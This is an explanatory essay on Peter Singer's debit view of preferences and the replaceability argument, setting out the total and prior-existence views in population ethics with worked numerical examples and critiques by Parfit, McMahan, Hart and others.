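# Peter Singer's debit view of preferences and the prior-existence view

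## Utilitarianism and the question of replacing one being with another

The debit view of preferences holds that creating an unsatisfied preference, or want, enters a debit in a kind of moral ledger, and that satisfying the preference later only cancels the debit, with no credit left over. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer put the view forward in *Practical Ethics*, a widely read textbook first published in 1979, with new editions in 1993 and 2011. He used it to explain why someone who kills a person cannot make up for it by creating another person. He had also been hesitating over whether such a decision should count the good of everyone an act would bring into existence (the total view) or only of those who exist or will exist whatever we decide (the prior-existence view).

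Most people would find it obvious that a new person does not make up for a dead one. It is not obvious to utilitarians, because of how they explain why killing is wrong.

### Two forms of utilitarianism

Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences. In *About Ethics*, the opening chapter of the book's third edition, Singer describes the classical form of the theory, in which an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness, minus suffering, for everyone affected as any alternative would. Philosophers call this hedonistic utilitarianism because it judges consequences only by pleasure and pain.

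Preference utilitarianism keeps this structure but judges an act by how far it satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. R. M. Hare, Singer's teacher at Oxford, developed the theory, and Singer declared himself a follower in all three editions of his book. In Singer's formula, an act that goes against any being's preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh that preference. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, quotes this formula at the start of a long critique. The theory considers the preferences people would have if they were calm and fully informed, so a passing whim or a wish based on a mistake doesn't count.

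In practice the two forms often agree. Singer told The Sun Magazine that most sentient beings strongly prefer to avoid pain and enjoy their lives, so an act that makes them miserable is usually wrong under both.

Hedonistic and preference utilitarianism differ over painless killing. Suppose a woman is poisoned and dies in her sleep without pain, and nobody misses her or ever finds out, so her death causes no suffering. A hedonistic utilitarian can still object that she has lost the pleasure she would have had in the rest of her life. Any further objection has to rest on how the killing affects other people. In a passage from their 2014 book, quoted in Zuolo's *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (2016), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer give grief among those close to the victim and fear among everyone else as reasons why killing humans is generally worse than killing animals, but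 neither occurs in this case.

A preference utilitarian can object to the killing on the woman's own account, because she wanted to go on living and did not. It makes no difference that she never felt disappointed, since a preference is satisfied when what is wanted comes about and frustrated when it does not, whatever anyone feels. Her death also frustrates nearly everything else she wanted to do, since most of it required her to be alive. This objection to killing is direct but not absolute, because her preferences are weighed along with everyone else's. Zuolo presses this point, arguing that Singer cannot exclude in theory a case where only her death would satisfy somebody else's stronger preferences.

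### Persons and merely conscious beings

A being can want to go on living only if it is aware of itself as something that exists now and could exist later. Singer calls a being of any species a "person" if it is rational and self-aware, and so able to have preferences about its own future. A chimpanzee may well be a person in this sense, but a newborn baby is not. Singer calls a being "merely conscious" if it feels pleasure and pain but is not aware of itself as existing over time.

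Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of the third edition, illustrates the difference by asking what happens when each kind of being falls asleep. A merely conscious animal falls asleep with no expectations or desires for the future, and wakes with no sense of having existed before. Suppose someone kills a group of such animals in their sleep, and the same number of new ones come into existence that otherwise would not have. Singer argues that, as far as the animals' own awareness goes, this is no different from the original group falling asleep and waking up. For beings of this kind, the experiences that begin with a birth cancel out those that end with a death. A person, however, may fall asleep wanting to finish a degree or have children. She still has those wishes while she is unconscious, so killing her goes against them.

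It is unclear how many animals are merely conscious. Commenting on the chapter, the philosopher Lori Gruen gave the example of a cow crossing a pasture towards greener grass. The cow has no concept of death, but if someone kills her painlessly on the way, she doesn't get something she wanted and had to stay alive to get. Singer partly conceded the point in his reply. He explained that between the second and third editions he had moved from a sharp cut-off to differences of degree, so that killing an animal with a little foresight is wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future. He mentioned research in which scrub jays appear to anticipate the future, and he was emphatic that he had never denied that dogs have future-directed preferences. All this may considerably reduce the number of beings classed as merely conscious, but the philosophical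 question remains unless there are none.

Merely conscious beings still count morally because they have an interest in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain while they are conscious, but in Singer's view they have no personal interest in continuing to live. McMahan observes that a pure preference utilitarian would then have no objection to killing them painlessly, which he finds very hard to believe. Singer avoided this conclusion by saying that such a killing is bad because it prevents pleasure the animal would otherwise have had. This is the hedonist's explanation, applied to cases where there is no preference to frustrate. But if the lost pleasure is the only thing wrong with killing an animal, then someone could apparently make up for it by producing the same amount of pleasure in another animal.

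### The replaceability argument

The best-known version of that thought comes from the British essayist Leslie Stephen. In a discussion of evolution in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896), he used farm animals as an example of how species that compete with one another also depend on one another. "The pig has a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon," he wrote, adding that if all the world were Jewish there would be no pigs. Stephen thought the pig benefits from this arrangement because, although it dies early, it gets a good sty, plenty to eat every day and a superior race of beings to look after it.

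Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, thought Stephen's argument was nonsense. In *The Philosopher and the Pig*, Salt (1896) pictured Stephen in front of a butcher's window, congratulating himself for benefiting this pig by eating its predecessor. The pig answers that nobody consulted it about being born, and that it never agreed to be butchered in return for its life. Salt's serious objection is that nobody can show that being born is an advantage to the pig, so the philosopher has no benefit to offer in exchange for its death.

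Salt's objection counts against Stephen's version, in which the same pig trades an early death for the chance to exist. The argument can also be made without this trade. Delon, in the 2016 encyclopedia entry *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, distinguishes the claim that a short happy life leaves the animal better off from the claim that it leaves the world better off, even if no animal gains. Singer is closer to the second claim when he describes the loss to one animal as compensated by the benefit to the next. He named this "the replaceability argument". In his sense, a being is replaceable if creating another being with an equally good life can make up for painlessly killing the first.

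Suppose a farmer's sty has room for one pig, and each pleasant year of life counts as one unit of pleasure. A pig that lives for ten years enjoys ten units. If the farmer kills it at the age of two, the other eight units never occur, and a single successor that also dies at two makes up for only two of them. Five pigs in a row, each living two years, bring the total back to ten. As a defence of farming, the argument therefore concerns a continuing practice of raising and killing. It also requires that the deaths be painless, that the lives be pleasant, and that nobody else lose by the arrangement. The replacements must be animals that would not have existed otherwise, so, as Delon notes, the argument doesn't cover wild-caught fish or game that breeds without human help.

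These conditions roughly describe the farms that some present-day defenders of meat admire. The American food writer Michael Pollan revived the argument in *The Omnivore's Dilemma* (2006), and the British chef Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall has defended meat similarly. *An Animal's Place* (Pollan, 2002) had already described one such place, Polyface Farm in Virginia, where Joel Salatin and his family raise cattle, pigs, chickens, rabbits, turkeys and sheep on 550 acres of grassland and forest, in a way meant to let each species live according to its nature. Pollan also argues that chickens as a species depend on the people who eat them and would die out if people granted them a right to life. This is a different argument from the utilitarian one, which has to concern individual chickens because a species does not feel pleasure.

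Hare also accepted the argument, and he thought replacing animals is required, not just permitted, wherever it produces the best result. Delon recalls Hare's example of a trout on a small farm in the English countryside. Hare said he would prefer such a fish's life, taken as a whole, to that of almost any wild fish, and to not existing.

Singer thinks hedonistic utilitarians can avoid replaceability, the idea that one being can make up for the loss of another, only by restricting whose good counts, as the prior-existence view does. Those who hold the total view have to accept replaceability at least in principle, because for them sentient beings (beings that can feel) matter only insofar as they make valuable experiences possible. He compares such beings to receptacles with something valuable inside. It does not matter if one breaks, as long as another can hold the contents and nothing spills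 in between.

Singer warns against taking the receptacle image too seriously. Pleasure exists only as some conscious being's experience, unlike a precious liquid, which exists whether or not it is in a jar and can be poured from one jar into another. Even on the total view, then, it would be a mistake to think of sentient beings as *merely* receptacles. The warning is fair, but it achieves less than one might hope, because the total pleasure in the sty can stay the same without anything passing from the dead pig to the new one. Singer adds that merely conscious beings come closer to fitting the image than persons do, since their preferences are for immediate things. Persons are individuals with their own lives to lead, and a preference utilitarian cannot regard them as containers for happiness at all.

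### Singer's three preliminary replies

Before examining the principle, Singer makes three points against the replaceability argument as a defence of eating meat. One is that the argument does not justify most of the meat people buy. Modern factory farms crowd animals together and restrict their movements so much that their lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them, and replacing one such life with another repeats the burden. Pollan and Fearnley-Whittingstall agree and tell their readers to avoid factory-farmed products. Even the better farms have trouble meeting the argument's conditions. Delon lists castration, the separation of mothers from their young and unreliable welfare labels among the obstacles. These objections depend on how farms are run, so better farms could overcome them.

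Singer next argues that if it is good to create happy life, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as it can. Small animals need less than people do, so the argument seems to imply that we should replace almost all humans with a far larger population of, say, happy mice. A meat eater will want to resist this, and might do so by finding a reason to prefer happy people to happy mice. But apart from areas fit only for pasture, land feeds more people when it is used to grow plants than when it is used to raise animals. If a field can feed ten people on beans and only three on beef, someone who wants more happy people should plant beans. Whichever answer the meat eater gives, the argument no longer supports eating meat, although this does not refute the principle that one happy being can replace another.

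The remaining reply is the most disturbing. Singer imagines a society in which parents can order a clone of each newborn child as a future organ donor. Technicians alter the clones as embryos so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. The clones grow in artificial wombs and live apart from other people, so that the parents won't become attached to them and hesitate to use their organs. They are happy and well looked after until someone kills them humanely and transplants their organs into the people they were cloned from, who by then are usually adults. The recipients' payments fund the next generation of clones. Buddhists object to the practice. A modern Leslie Stephen could reply that the clone has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs, and that if all the world were Buddhist there would be no clones.

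Anyone who accepts the argument for pigs but rejects it for the clones needs to explain the difference. The difference cannot be mental ability, because Singer stipulates that the pigs and the clones do not differ in it, and appealing to the fact that the clones are human is what he calls speciesism, favouring human beings simply because of their species. The case shows that the two practices are either both acceptable or both wrong, but it does not show that they are wrong. McMahan recounts that by 1985 Singer had accepted that replaceability must extend to humans at a similar mental level, including fetuses and newborn infants. McMahan says this claim caused the public attacks on Singer. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, some opponents in Germany, Austria and Switzerland were so hostile to the book's views on euthanasia that they tried to prevent any discussion of its arguments.

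Singer grants that his three points make the replaceability argument less attractive without addressing its central claim. That claim can be tested without farms, by imagining a good life ended by a painless, secret killing. For a merely conscious being, he is prepared to say that a new life can make up for the one taken. For a person, he says it cannot, because she wanted to go on living and her death frustrates that want. But her replacement would also be a person, with wants that could be satisfied and were perhaps just as strong. Singer therefore has to explain why satisfying those wants would not make up for the life taken.

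## The total view and the prior-existence view

Satisfying a new person's wants can make up for a death only if those wants count, which is in question when she exists only because someone chose to create her. Singer takes up this question before the debit view and discusses it in terms of pleasure. In *What's Wrong with Killing?* (2011), the fourth chapter of the third edition, he points out that we can reduce the pleasure in the world either by making pleasant lives less pleasant or by ending them. The first leaves someone worse off than she would have been, but killing her painlessly leaves nobody in that position, because she no longer exists to miss anything.

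The distinction between killing someone and reducing their pleasures can look like a quibble, since killing cuts those pleasures to zero. Singer replies that most of us make a parallel distinction when pleasure increases. Cheering up a lonely neighbour seems good in a way that adding one more cheerful person to the street does not. Yet if killing is bad because it destroys future pleasure, then creating a pleasant life ought to be good because it adds pleasure. Singer sees two ways for a utilitarian to respond.

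### Whose good counts

On the total view, we should maximize total pleasure minus total pain, and it makes no difference whether we do so by improving existing lives or adding new ones. On the prior-existence view, we should be concerned only with beings who already exist or who will exist regardless of what we do. Singer states both views in terms of pleasure, but Persson (1995) notes in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* that they carry over easily to preference utilitarianism.

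McMahan complains that the name "prior existence" is misleading because it seems to cover only those who exist now. Suppose a firm buries a canister of poison in a forest, where it will leak in 150 years and injure people who would have existed whether or not the firm buried it. None of them exists when the firm makes its decision, but the prior-existence view counts their injuries in full. Who counts depends on which decision we are considering. A child whose parents are still deciding whether to have her does not count in their decision, but she can still count in the firm's if the firm has no influence on whether she comes into existence.

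McMahan prefers to call the view "narrow individual-affecting", because on this view an act's effects on well-being matter only if they are better or worse for some individual. He argues that never existing can't be worse for anyone, since there is nobody for whom it would be worse.

The prior-existence view differs from moral actualism, which *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines as the view that only actual people count, meaning those who have existed, do exist or will exist. If the parents have their child, she is an actual person, so an actualist counts her. On the prior-existence view, she does not count in their decision, because her existence depends on what they decide.

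The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit found a further difficulty in the phrase "those who will exist anyway". In *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), partly a reply to an early paper by Singer, he imagined a woman who plans to conceive in a few months and needs treatment now. Without it, any child she then conceives will have a disability. The treatment won't change when she conceives, so she would have the same child with or without it, and refusing it would make that child worse off. But she could also remain childless, so whether the child exists depends on what she does. Singer's wording, taken literally, therefore leaves this child out. A defender of the view would do better to compare options two at a time and count everyone who exists in both.

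On the total view, the four successors' eight units of pleasure cancel the eight that the farmer's first pig loses by dying at two. On the prior-existence view, the successors do not count in the decision to kill, because they will exist only if the farmer kills the first pig, so their pleasure cannot offset its loss. Singer concludes that on this view it is normally wrong to kill animals for food, since the pleasure of eating them would not outweigh the months or years of pleasant life they lose.

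### The couple who could have children

Singer tests the total view on a couple deciding whether to have children. Having children would interrupt their careers at a crucial stage and force them to give up backcountry hiking, their favourite recreation, for at least a few years. It would also bring them joy and fulfilment. Singer stipulates that these gains and losses balance, as do the effects on everyone else. The couple live in a rich country and can give their children a good start, so the children would probably enjoy their lives.

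If the parents' gains and losses are ten units each and the pleasure in their child's life is sixty, then on the prior-existence view having the child and not having her are equally good. On the total view, having her is better by sixty units, and the couple should treat her likely pleasure as a significant reason to have her. Singer doubts that many couples would. The philosopher Jan Narveson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, described the ordinary attitude as being in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people".

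How badly this damages the total view depends on what else its defender believes. Someone could agree that the child's happiness is a reason to have her, yet deny that the couple do anything wrong by going hiking instead. A utilitarian who says we must always bring about the best outcome we can does not have that option. In *Problems of Population Theory*, McMahan (1981) concluded that on the total view it would normally be wrong to remain childless, and that it could be better to enlarge a population even if everyone in the larger population were worse off than everyone in the smaller one. For example, a hundred people with fifty units each have 5,000 in total, while three hundred people with twenty units each have 6,000.

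### The miserable child

Singer's next example counts against the prior-existence view, which has looked more sensible so far. A couple are considering conceiving a child who would be thoroughly miserable and die before the age of two, perhaps because of a genetic defect. We would think it wrong for them to conceive this child knowingly. But she will exist only if they conceive her, so on the prior-existence view her pain doesn't count in their decision, just as the happy child's pleasure didn't. If the effects on everyone else balance, the view implies that conceiving her is no worse than not conceiving her.

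In his 1981 article McMahan called the common judgement about these two cases "the Asymmetry". According to this judgement, if a life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong reason not to create it, but if a life would be worth living, that is no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create it. Each of Singer's two views accounts for half of this judgement. On the total view, the miserable child's pain is a reason against conceiving her, but the happy child's pleasure is an equally good reason for conceiving that child. On the prior-existence view, neither is a reason.

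Singer offers defenders of the prior-existence view one reply, which he says is not very good. The reply is that conceiving the miserable child is not directly wrong, but once she exists she counts, and because her life can contain nothing but misery, we should end her life. Singer calls this "at best, paradoxical". It implies that parents do nothing wrong by conceiving a child even when they know that it will be their duty to kill her.

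This is not quite a contradiction, because the child does not count when her parents decide whether to conceive her but does count when they decide whether to end her life. But the parents can foresee the second decision when they make the first, and the prior-existence view gives them no reason to avoid it. The law makes the problem worse, because in most societies ending the child's life would be a crime with a long prison sentence, which might give the parents an overriding reason not to do it. Singer then supposes that the child is likely to live in misery for several decades. On the prior-existence view, her parents still did nothing wrong in conceiving her.

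Singer's early paper argued that it is wrong to conceive a child who will predictably be miserable, because infanticide would then become a duty and tends to have bad effects on other people. Parfit replied that there might be no infanticide, since a hospital might keep the child alive. The hospital staff would be acting wrongly by Singer's standards, but Singer could not count their wrongdoing as a bad effect in itself. Doctors might even learn something from the case, making the effects on other people slightly good. Singer would then have to say that the child's predictable misery is no reason against conceiving the child.

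Other philosophers have looked for a better explanation of the asymmetry. One possible explanation, which McMahan set out in 1981, is that coming into existence can be bad for someone, and that an act is worse only if there is or will be a person for whom it is worse. The miserable child will be such a person. If the happy child's parents decide against having her, there will never be anyone for whom that was worse. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a similar position using a button that would bring a man named Zeke into existence for sixty years of suffering and no happiness. On this position, Zeke's suffering counts against pressing the button, although he will not exist unless someone presses it. This approach explains both halves of the asymmetry, but only by dropping the rule that defines the prior-existence view.

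By contrast, Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that the asymmetry seems intuitive at first but loses its appeal on reflection. If Chappell is right, the hiking couple are much less of a problem for the total view. Singer came to think that if we do something bad by knowingly creating a miserable being, it is hard to explain why we do not do something good by creating a happy one. The debit view is his attempt to explain this.

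### The two women

The prior-existence view also has a problem in cases where everyone's life is well worth living. Singer takes an example from Parfit in which two women are each planning to have a child. The first is three months pregnant when her doctor tells her that the fetus has a defect that will significantly lower the child's quality of life, though the life will still be worth living. She can cure the defect by taking a pill that has no side effects. The second woman has not yet conceived, but she has a temporary condition that will give any child she conceives in the next three months the same defect, and no treatment will be able to cure it. If she waits three months, her child will not have the defect.

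Parfit expects us to agree that the pregnant woman should take the pill and that the other woman should wait. Suppose neither does, and waiting would have been no harder than taking the pill. Then they seem to have acted equally wrongly. But only the pregnant woman has harmed her child, who can truthfully say, "If you had taken the pill, my life would have been better." The other woman's child cannot say this. If her mother had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and this one would never have existed.

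In his 1976 version of the case, Parfit defended this step against two doubts. Some philosophers think that a person could have come from different cells, or even from different parents, if the resulting child were similar enough. Even on that view, children conceived months apart would be different people, because they are as unlike as ordinary siblings. Parfit also denied that the mother harms her child simply by giving her a life with a disability. This child could not have had a life without the disability, and a surgeon who removes a patient's leg to save his life does not harm him in any morally relevant sense.

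Singer suggests that the woman who refused to wait may have done wrong by not creating the child she would have had if she had waited. He argues that she can't have done wrong by creating the child she has, because that child has an adequate quality of life. Anyone who accepts his suggestion gives weight to the interests of a being who would exist only if the woman chose to create it, and so rejects the prior-existence view "in favour of the total view, or something closer to it".

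Suppose a life with the defect is worth fifty units and a life without it seventy. On both views, the pregnant woman's refusal leaves her child twenty units worse off. On the total view, the other woman's refusal is also worse by twenty units. On the prior-existence view, her refusal involves no loss, because the existence of each child she might have depends on her choice.

The case counts heavily against the prior-existence view but gives less support to the total view, since "something closer to it" could mean many things. Narveson, for example, proposed that people may decide for themselves whether to have a child, but that if they can choose which child to have, they should have the happier one. Under this rule, the woman who would not wait acted wrongly, but the hiking couple did not. McMahan objected that Narveson was not entitled to the rule, because Narveson wanted to consider only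 effects on particular people, and no particular person is worse off when a woman breaks it. Parfit had a similar complaint about reading "do the best for your child" to cover any child you might have. He thought this seemed "a cheat", because it treats a group of possible people as if they were one actual person. The rule may still be right, but anyone who adopts it admits that the prior-existence view leaves something out.

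### Business As Usual

Singer knows that some readers are unsure whether the two women act equally wrongly, so he adds a case about climate change, adapted from Parfit's Depletion case. Under a policy called Business As Usual, we go on using the cheapest energy available and give ourselves, our children and perhaps our grandchildren a high standard of living. Sometime in the next century things get much worse and stay that way for several centuries, though people's lives are still worth living. Under a policy called Sustainability, we quickly stop using fossil fuels, travel less, eat less meat and change our industries. This makes the next few generations slightly worse off and later generations much better off for many centuries. Across all generations, Sustainability has much better consequences.

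If we choose Business As Usual out of selfishness, we have surely done something wrong, but it is hard to say whom we have wronged. People would travel to different places and take jobs in different towns under Business As Usual than under Sustainability, so they would meet different partners and have different children. Parfit pointed out in 1976 that even couples who would have married anyway would conceive at different times, and that "a mere fuel crisis" is enough to change the timing of many conceptions. After a few generations, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Singer imagines us leaving a document for the people of the twenty-third century, explaining that Sustainability would not have made them better off, because they would never have existed under that policy.

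Suppose that the same number of people live under either policy. Suppose also that Sustainability leaves each of the next three generations five units worse off than under Business As Usual, and each of the ten generations after them thirty units better off than their counterparts under Business As Usual. The total view favors Sustainability, because the gain of 300 units outweighs the loss of fifteen. On the prior-existence view, only the loss counts, because the ten later generations would consist of different people under each policy, so we should choose Business As Usual. Singer finds this unacceptable. He thinks we can condemn Business As Usual only by comparing the people who will exist with the people who would have existed instead.

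The climate case is harder for a defender of the prior-existence view to evade than the case of the two women. The defender could say that the woman who refused to wait acted wrongly because her husband or her other children will suffer from her decision. But Business As Usual benefits the people who will exist anyway, so appealing to its effects on them strengthens the case for the bad policy.

In an essay that McMahan discusses, Thomas Schwartz accepted the conclusion and argued, with some later qualifications, that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the distant future. Schwartz thought obligations must always be owed to particular people, and McMahan found no argument for this beyond Schwartz's failure to see how it could be otherwise. Richard Sikora, writing in the same collection, thought any theory with this sort of consequence could be dismissed "out of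 hand".

Some positions fall between the two views. *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, which reports an online survey, describes a position called "person-affecting priority", on which we should choose depletion unless the long-term damage is great enough or the short-term benefit too small. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer make a related suggestion in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They say that even someone who finds the prior-existence view more plausible might be mistaken, and should therefore give the life of a possible future being some value, perhaps ten per cent of the value of a similar existing life. At that rate, the 300 units in the climate case count as thirty, which still outweighs the fifteen.

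### Same-number and different-number choices

In a comment on Singer's chapter, Leslie Francis asked whether replacement pigs count if people who may never exist count in the climate case. Singer counts contingent people when he defends Sustainability, but he does not accept that creating a new person can make up for killing an existing one. Francis thought he had not fully explained how he could hold both positions. Singer says that the case of the two women brings us only "a step closer" to replaceability.

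In a 2025 essay, McMahan challenges even that step. Parfit distinguished choices in which the same number of people exist whatever we choose from choices in which the number differs. The woman who could wait will have one child either way. Singer does not say how many people would live under each climate policy, but his argument is about how well off they would be and works equally well if the numbers are equal. Replacement is a different-number choice, because one pig exists over the ten years if the farmer lets the first pig live out its life, and five exist if he keeps replacing it.

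McMahan uses two comparisons to show why this matters. Parfit thought the reason to create someone who will live to eighty, instead of someone else who will live to sixty, is as strong as the reason to save a sixty-year-old who will then live to eighty. Twenty years of life are at stake in both cases. The second comparison is between saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, and creating a new person who will live to sixty. Sixty years of good life are at stake in both cases, but McMahan finds it difficult to believe that the reason to create the new person is as strong as the reason to save the twenty-year-old. He adds that Parfit never claimed it was.

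Someone who applies the ten per cent weighting could agree with Singer about the climate and still reject replacement, because the four later pigs' eight units would count as 0.8, against the eight the first pig loses. De Lazari-Radek and Singer proposed the figure only as an example of how to allow for being mistaken, but the arithmetic is the same for anyone who thinks contingent beings really do matter less.

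Singer had earlier tried to repair the prior-existence view by suggesting that "those who will exist anyway" could refer to a number of lives instead of to particular people. To compare two policies, we take the number of people who will exist whichever we choose and look at the best-off people in each outcome, up to that number. This gives the right answer for the woman who could wait, since the number is one and seventy units are more than fifty. Parfit then showed a problem with the rule by applying it to populations of different sizes, each with a luckier and a less lucky half. The figures below fit his example.

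| Population | Number of people | Luckier half | Less lucky half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 110 | 90 | 100 |
| B | 2 million | 102 | 70 | 86 |
| C | 4 million | 90 | 60 | 75 |

Under the rule, B is better than A, because the best-off million people in B have 102 units each and the million people in A average 100. C is better than B, because the best-off two million in C have 90 each and the two million in B average 86. But A is better than C, because the best-off million in C have only 90 each. So whichever population we choose, another is better under the rule. Singer hoped that such circles would not arise in practice. Parfit replied that his example was realistic, since it requires only that some people are luckier than others and that a growing population lowers the quality of life.

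McMahan agrees with Singer that the case of the two women and similar cases challenge the prior-existence view, but objects that they do not show that one being can replace another, even when neither is self-aware. Singer can still appeal to the case of the miserable child, because having that child instead of none is a different-number choice. If her misery is a reason not to create her, then a happy being's pleasure may be a reason to create it. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry will reject this inference, but McMahan agrees that there is a reason to create a well-off individual when the alternative is to create nobody. But he thinks this reason is weaker than the reason to provide the same benefit to an individual who already has an interest in it.

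## The debit view and the cases it was meant to explain

Singer relies on a person's wish to go on living to explain why a new person cannot make up for her death. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this explanation failed. In his May 1980 review of the first edition of *Practical Ethics* in The New York Review of Books, he suggested that utilitarians of any kind must regard persons as replaceable in the same way as other conscious beings.

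Hart pointed out that preference utilitarians still try to maximize something, though it is the satisfaction of preferences rather than happiness. They also accept that other people's preferences can outweigh a person's wish to live. Hart asked why new preferences "created to take their place" could not outweigh it too.

Suppose the woman who is poisoned and dies in her sleep makes room for a new person, who will want to live as strongly as she did and be just as likely to get what he wants. As McMahan spells out Hart's conclusion, it could then be permissible to kill her, provided the side effects were equal. Singer replied in a letter to the same paper that August and returned to the challenge in the second and third editions of his book.

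### Creating a preference in order to satisfy it

Singer agrees that preference utilitarians should maximize the satisfaction of preferences, but he denies that this settles how to value what he calls a "package deal", in which we create a preference and then satisfy it. A doctor who wants to cure as many patients as possible could infect healthy people and then cure them, but nobody would admire her for the extra cures. But illness is bad for people in a way that wanting something may not be, so Singer needs a separate argument about preferences.

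Singer's argument uses a test that he shares with Hare. To judge an act, we imagine ourselves in the position of everyone it affects and ask what we would want in their place. If we imagine having an unsatisfied preference, we want it to be satisfied, other things being equal. Singer thinks this is self-evident, because wanting this is what it is to have an unsatisfied preference. So it is good to satisfy a preference that already exists. But whether we would want to acquire a new preference and then satisfy it depends on what the preference is.

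People who expect a good dinner sometimes go for a walk first to make sure they will be hungry. People also take supposed aphrodisiacs when they expect to be able to satisfy the resulting desire. In both cases they create a desire in order to satisfy it, and they are glad to have it. But people don't make themselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water to drink.

Singer explains the difference by what people already want. Most people prefer more pleasure to less, and a good appetite makes dinner more pleasant, so the walk helps them get something they wanted before they set out. Thirst is more like a privation, a lack of something we need, and quenching it may bring us nothing else we wanted.

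Suppose a man wants to enjoy his evening, and this wish has a strength of ten units. If he sits down to dinner without an appetite, the evening will satisfy only seven units of the wish. If he goes for a walk first, he will be hungry, dinner will satisfy his hunger, and the evening will satisfy the wish in full. The walk gains him three units, all from the wish he had at the start, so the hunger he created and then satisfied need not be counted separately.

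Singer concludes that creating and satisfying a preference is "in itself neither good nor bad", and that there is no point in creating a desire just to satisfy it. This follows if older preferences explain both why we welcome an appetite and why we refuse thirst.

Persson was not sure that Singer's explanation fitted this conclusion. In the second edition, Singer wrote that the value of creating and satisfying a desire depends on whether the experience as a whole will be desirable or undesirable. In a note to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, Persson observed that this sounds like classical utilitarianism. He found it hard to square with the moral ledger, in which even a desirable experience never leaves a credit. The third edition contains an answer, because Singer measures the desirability of the experience there by our other longstanding preferences. On this reading, the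 pleasure of the dinner matters because the man wanted pleasure. The answer works only if older preferences can explain every case in which we are right to welcome a new desire, and McMahan thinks they cannot.

The walker already exists and has other preferences to consult, but a child who has not been conceived has none, so it is not obvious how to apply the test to her. Hare thought the test could still be applied. He argued that because he enjoyed his life, he was pleased that his parents had not aborted the fetus he developed from. He concluded that, other things being equal, we should not abort a fetus if we expect it to become a person who will enjoy being alive. Singer notes that the same reasoning could justify breeding animals that will have happy lives before we kill them painlessly.

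Singer objects that putting ourselves in the place of someone who exists is very different from putting ourselves in the place of someone who might never exist. When we help an existing person, we satisfy preferences she already has, but when we create a person, we create the preferences too. Someone's thirst is a reason to give her water, but it doesn't follow that we have a reason to make people thirsty and then give them water. Hare could reply that a life someone is glad to have is not much like thirst. But Singer is right that being pleased to exist presupposes existing, so Hare's pleasure cannot by itself show that there was a reason to bring him into existence.

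### The moral ledger

Singer pictures his conclusion as a moral ledger in which creating a preference opens a debit and satisfying the preference only cancels it. If a hiker's desire for water has a strength of six, the ledger stands at minus six until she drinks and at zero afterwards, so giving her water makes things better by six units. But if we had made her thirsty, giving her water would only return the ledger to where it was before we did so.

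In *The Empty Universe* (2011), the philosopher Jean Kazez illustrates the debit view with an example. Suppose you use a trick to give a friend a strong desire for marshmallows, and then let him eat lots of them. Kazez doubts that you have done any positive good. On the debit view, making him want the marshmallows was bad, and feeding him only cancelled that out.

One of Kazez's readers proposed a different scoring system, with plus one for a satisfied preference, minus one for an unsatisfied preference and zero for no preference. Kazez answered that it would then be a good idea to implant a desire for marshmallows and satisfy it, a conclusion the debit view is supposed to avoid. The reader agreed, but added that whoever creates a preference takes the risk that it will never be satisfied.

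Singer uses the ledger to reply to Hart. If someone kills a woman who wants to live, her wish leaves a debit that nobody can cancel. A new person's wish to live creates a separate debit, and satisfying it cancels only that debit, which doesn't make up for the woman's death.

Singer also thinks the ledger explains the asymmetry between creating a miserable child and creating a happy one. If we create a child and cannot satisfy most of her preferences, we create debits that we cannot cancel. If her preferences will be satisfied, the debits will disappear, and Singer calls this "ethically neutral".

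Singer similarly explains why the woman who will not wait acts just as wrongly as the pregnant woman who will not take the pill. Neither goes against any preference that exists when she decides, but each needlessly brings about a child who is likely to have a larger negative balance than a child she could have had instead. Business As Usual is wrong for the same reason, because it leaves larger negative balances than Sustainability would. Singer can say this without finding anyone who is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

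### Three scoring rules

These explanations are easier to check with formulas. Singer does not give any, so the ones below are a reconstruction. They assume that we can measure the strengths of everyone's preferences on a single scale and add them. S is the total strength of the preferences that end up satisfied, and F is the total for those that end up frustrated.

- Total view: S − F, for everyone who would exist.
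- Prior-existence view: S − F, but only for those who exist or will exist whatever we decide.
- Debit view: −F, for everyone who would exist.

The rule that Kazez's reader proposed is S − F with every preference given a strength of one. On both the debit view and the total view, we have to consider people whose existence depends on our decision, but on the debit view their satisfied preferences add nothing to the score.

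Leaving out S often doesn't change how the options rank. When a decision affects whether people get what they want but not what they want, S + F is the same whichever option we choose. If we call this sum T, then S equals T − F, and S − F equals T − 2F. Since T is fixed, T − 2F and −F both go up whenever F goes down, so S − F and −F rank the options in the same order.

Suppose a man has preferences with a total strength of 100. One job would frustrate 20 units of them, and another only five. The jobs score 60 and 90 under S − F, and −20 and −5 under −F. The second job is better under both formulas, by 30 points under the first and 15 under the second. The gap under S − F is always twice the gap under −F, so the formulas also agree about gambles, as long as the gambles do not change what he wants. A utilitarian who dealt only with existing people and fixed wants would never have to choose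 between the two formulas.

The formulas can disagree only when a decision adds or removes preferences. If we give someone a new preference of strength ten and then satisfy it, S − F rises by ten and −F does not change. If we leave it frustrated, both scores fall by ten. A drug might stop a pianist from wanting to play when she would otherwise have played happily for years. Under S − F, the drug destroys something valuable, but under −F it does no harm unless it frustrates some other wish of hers, such as the wish to go on loving music.

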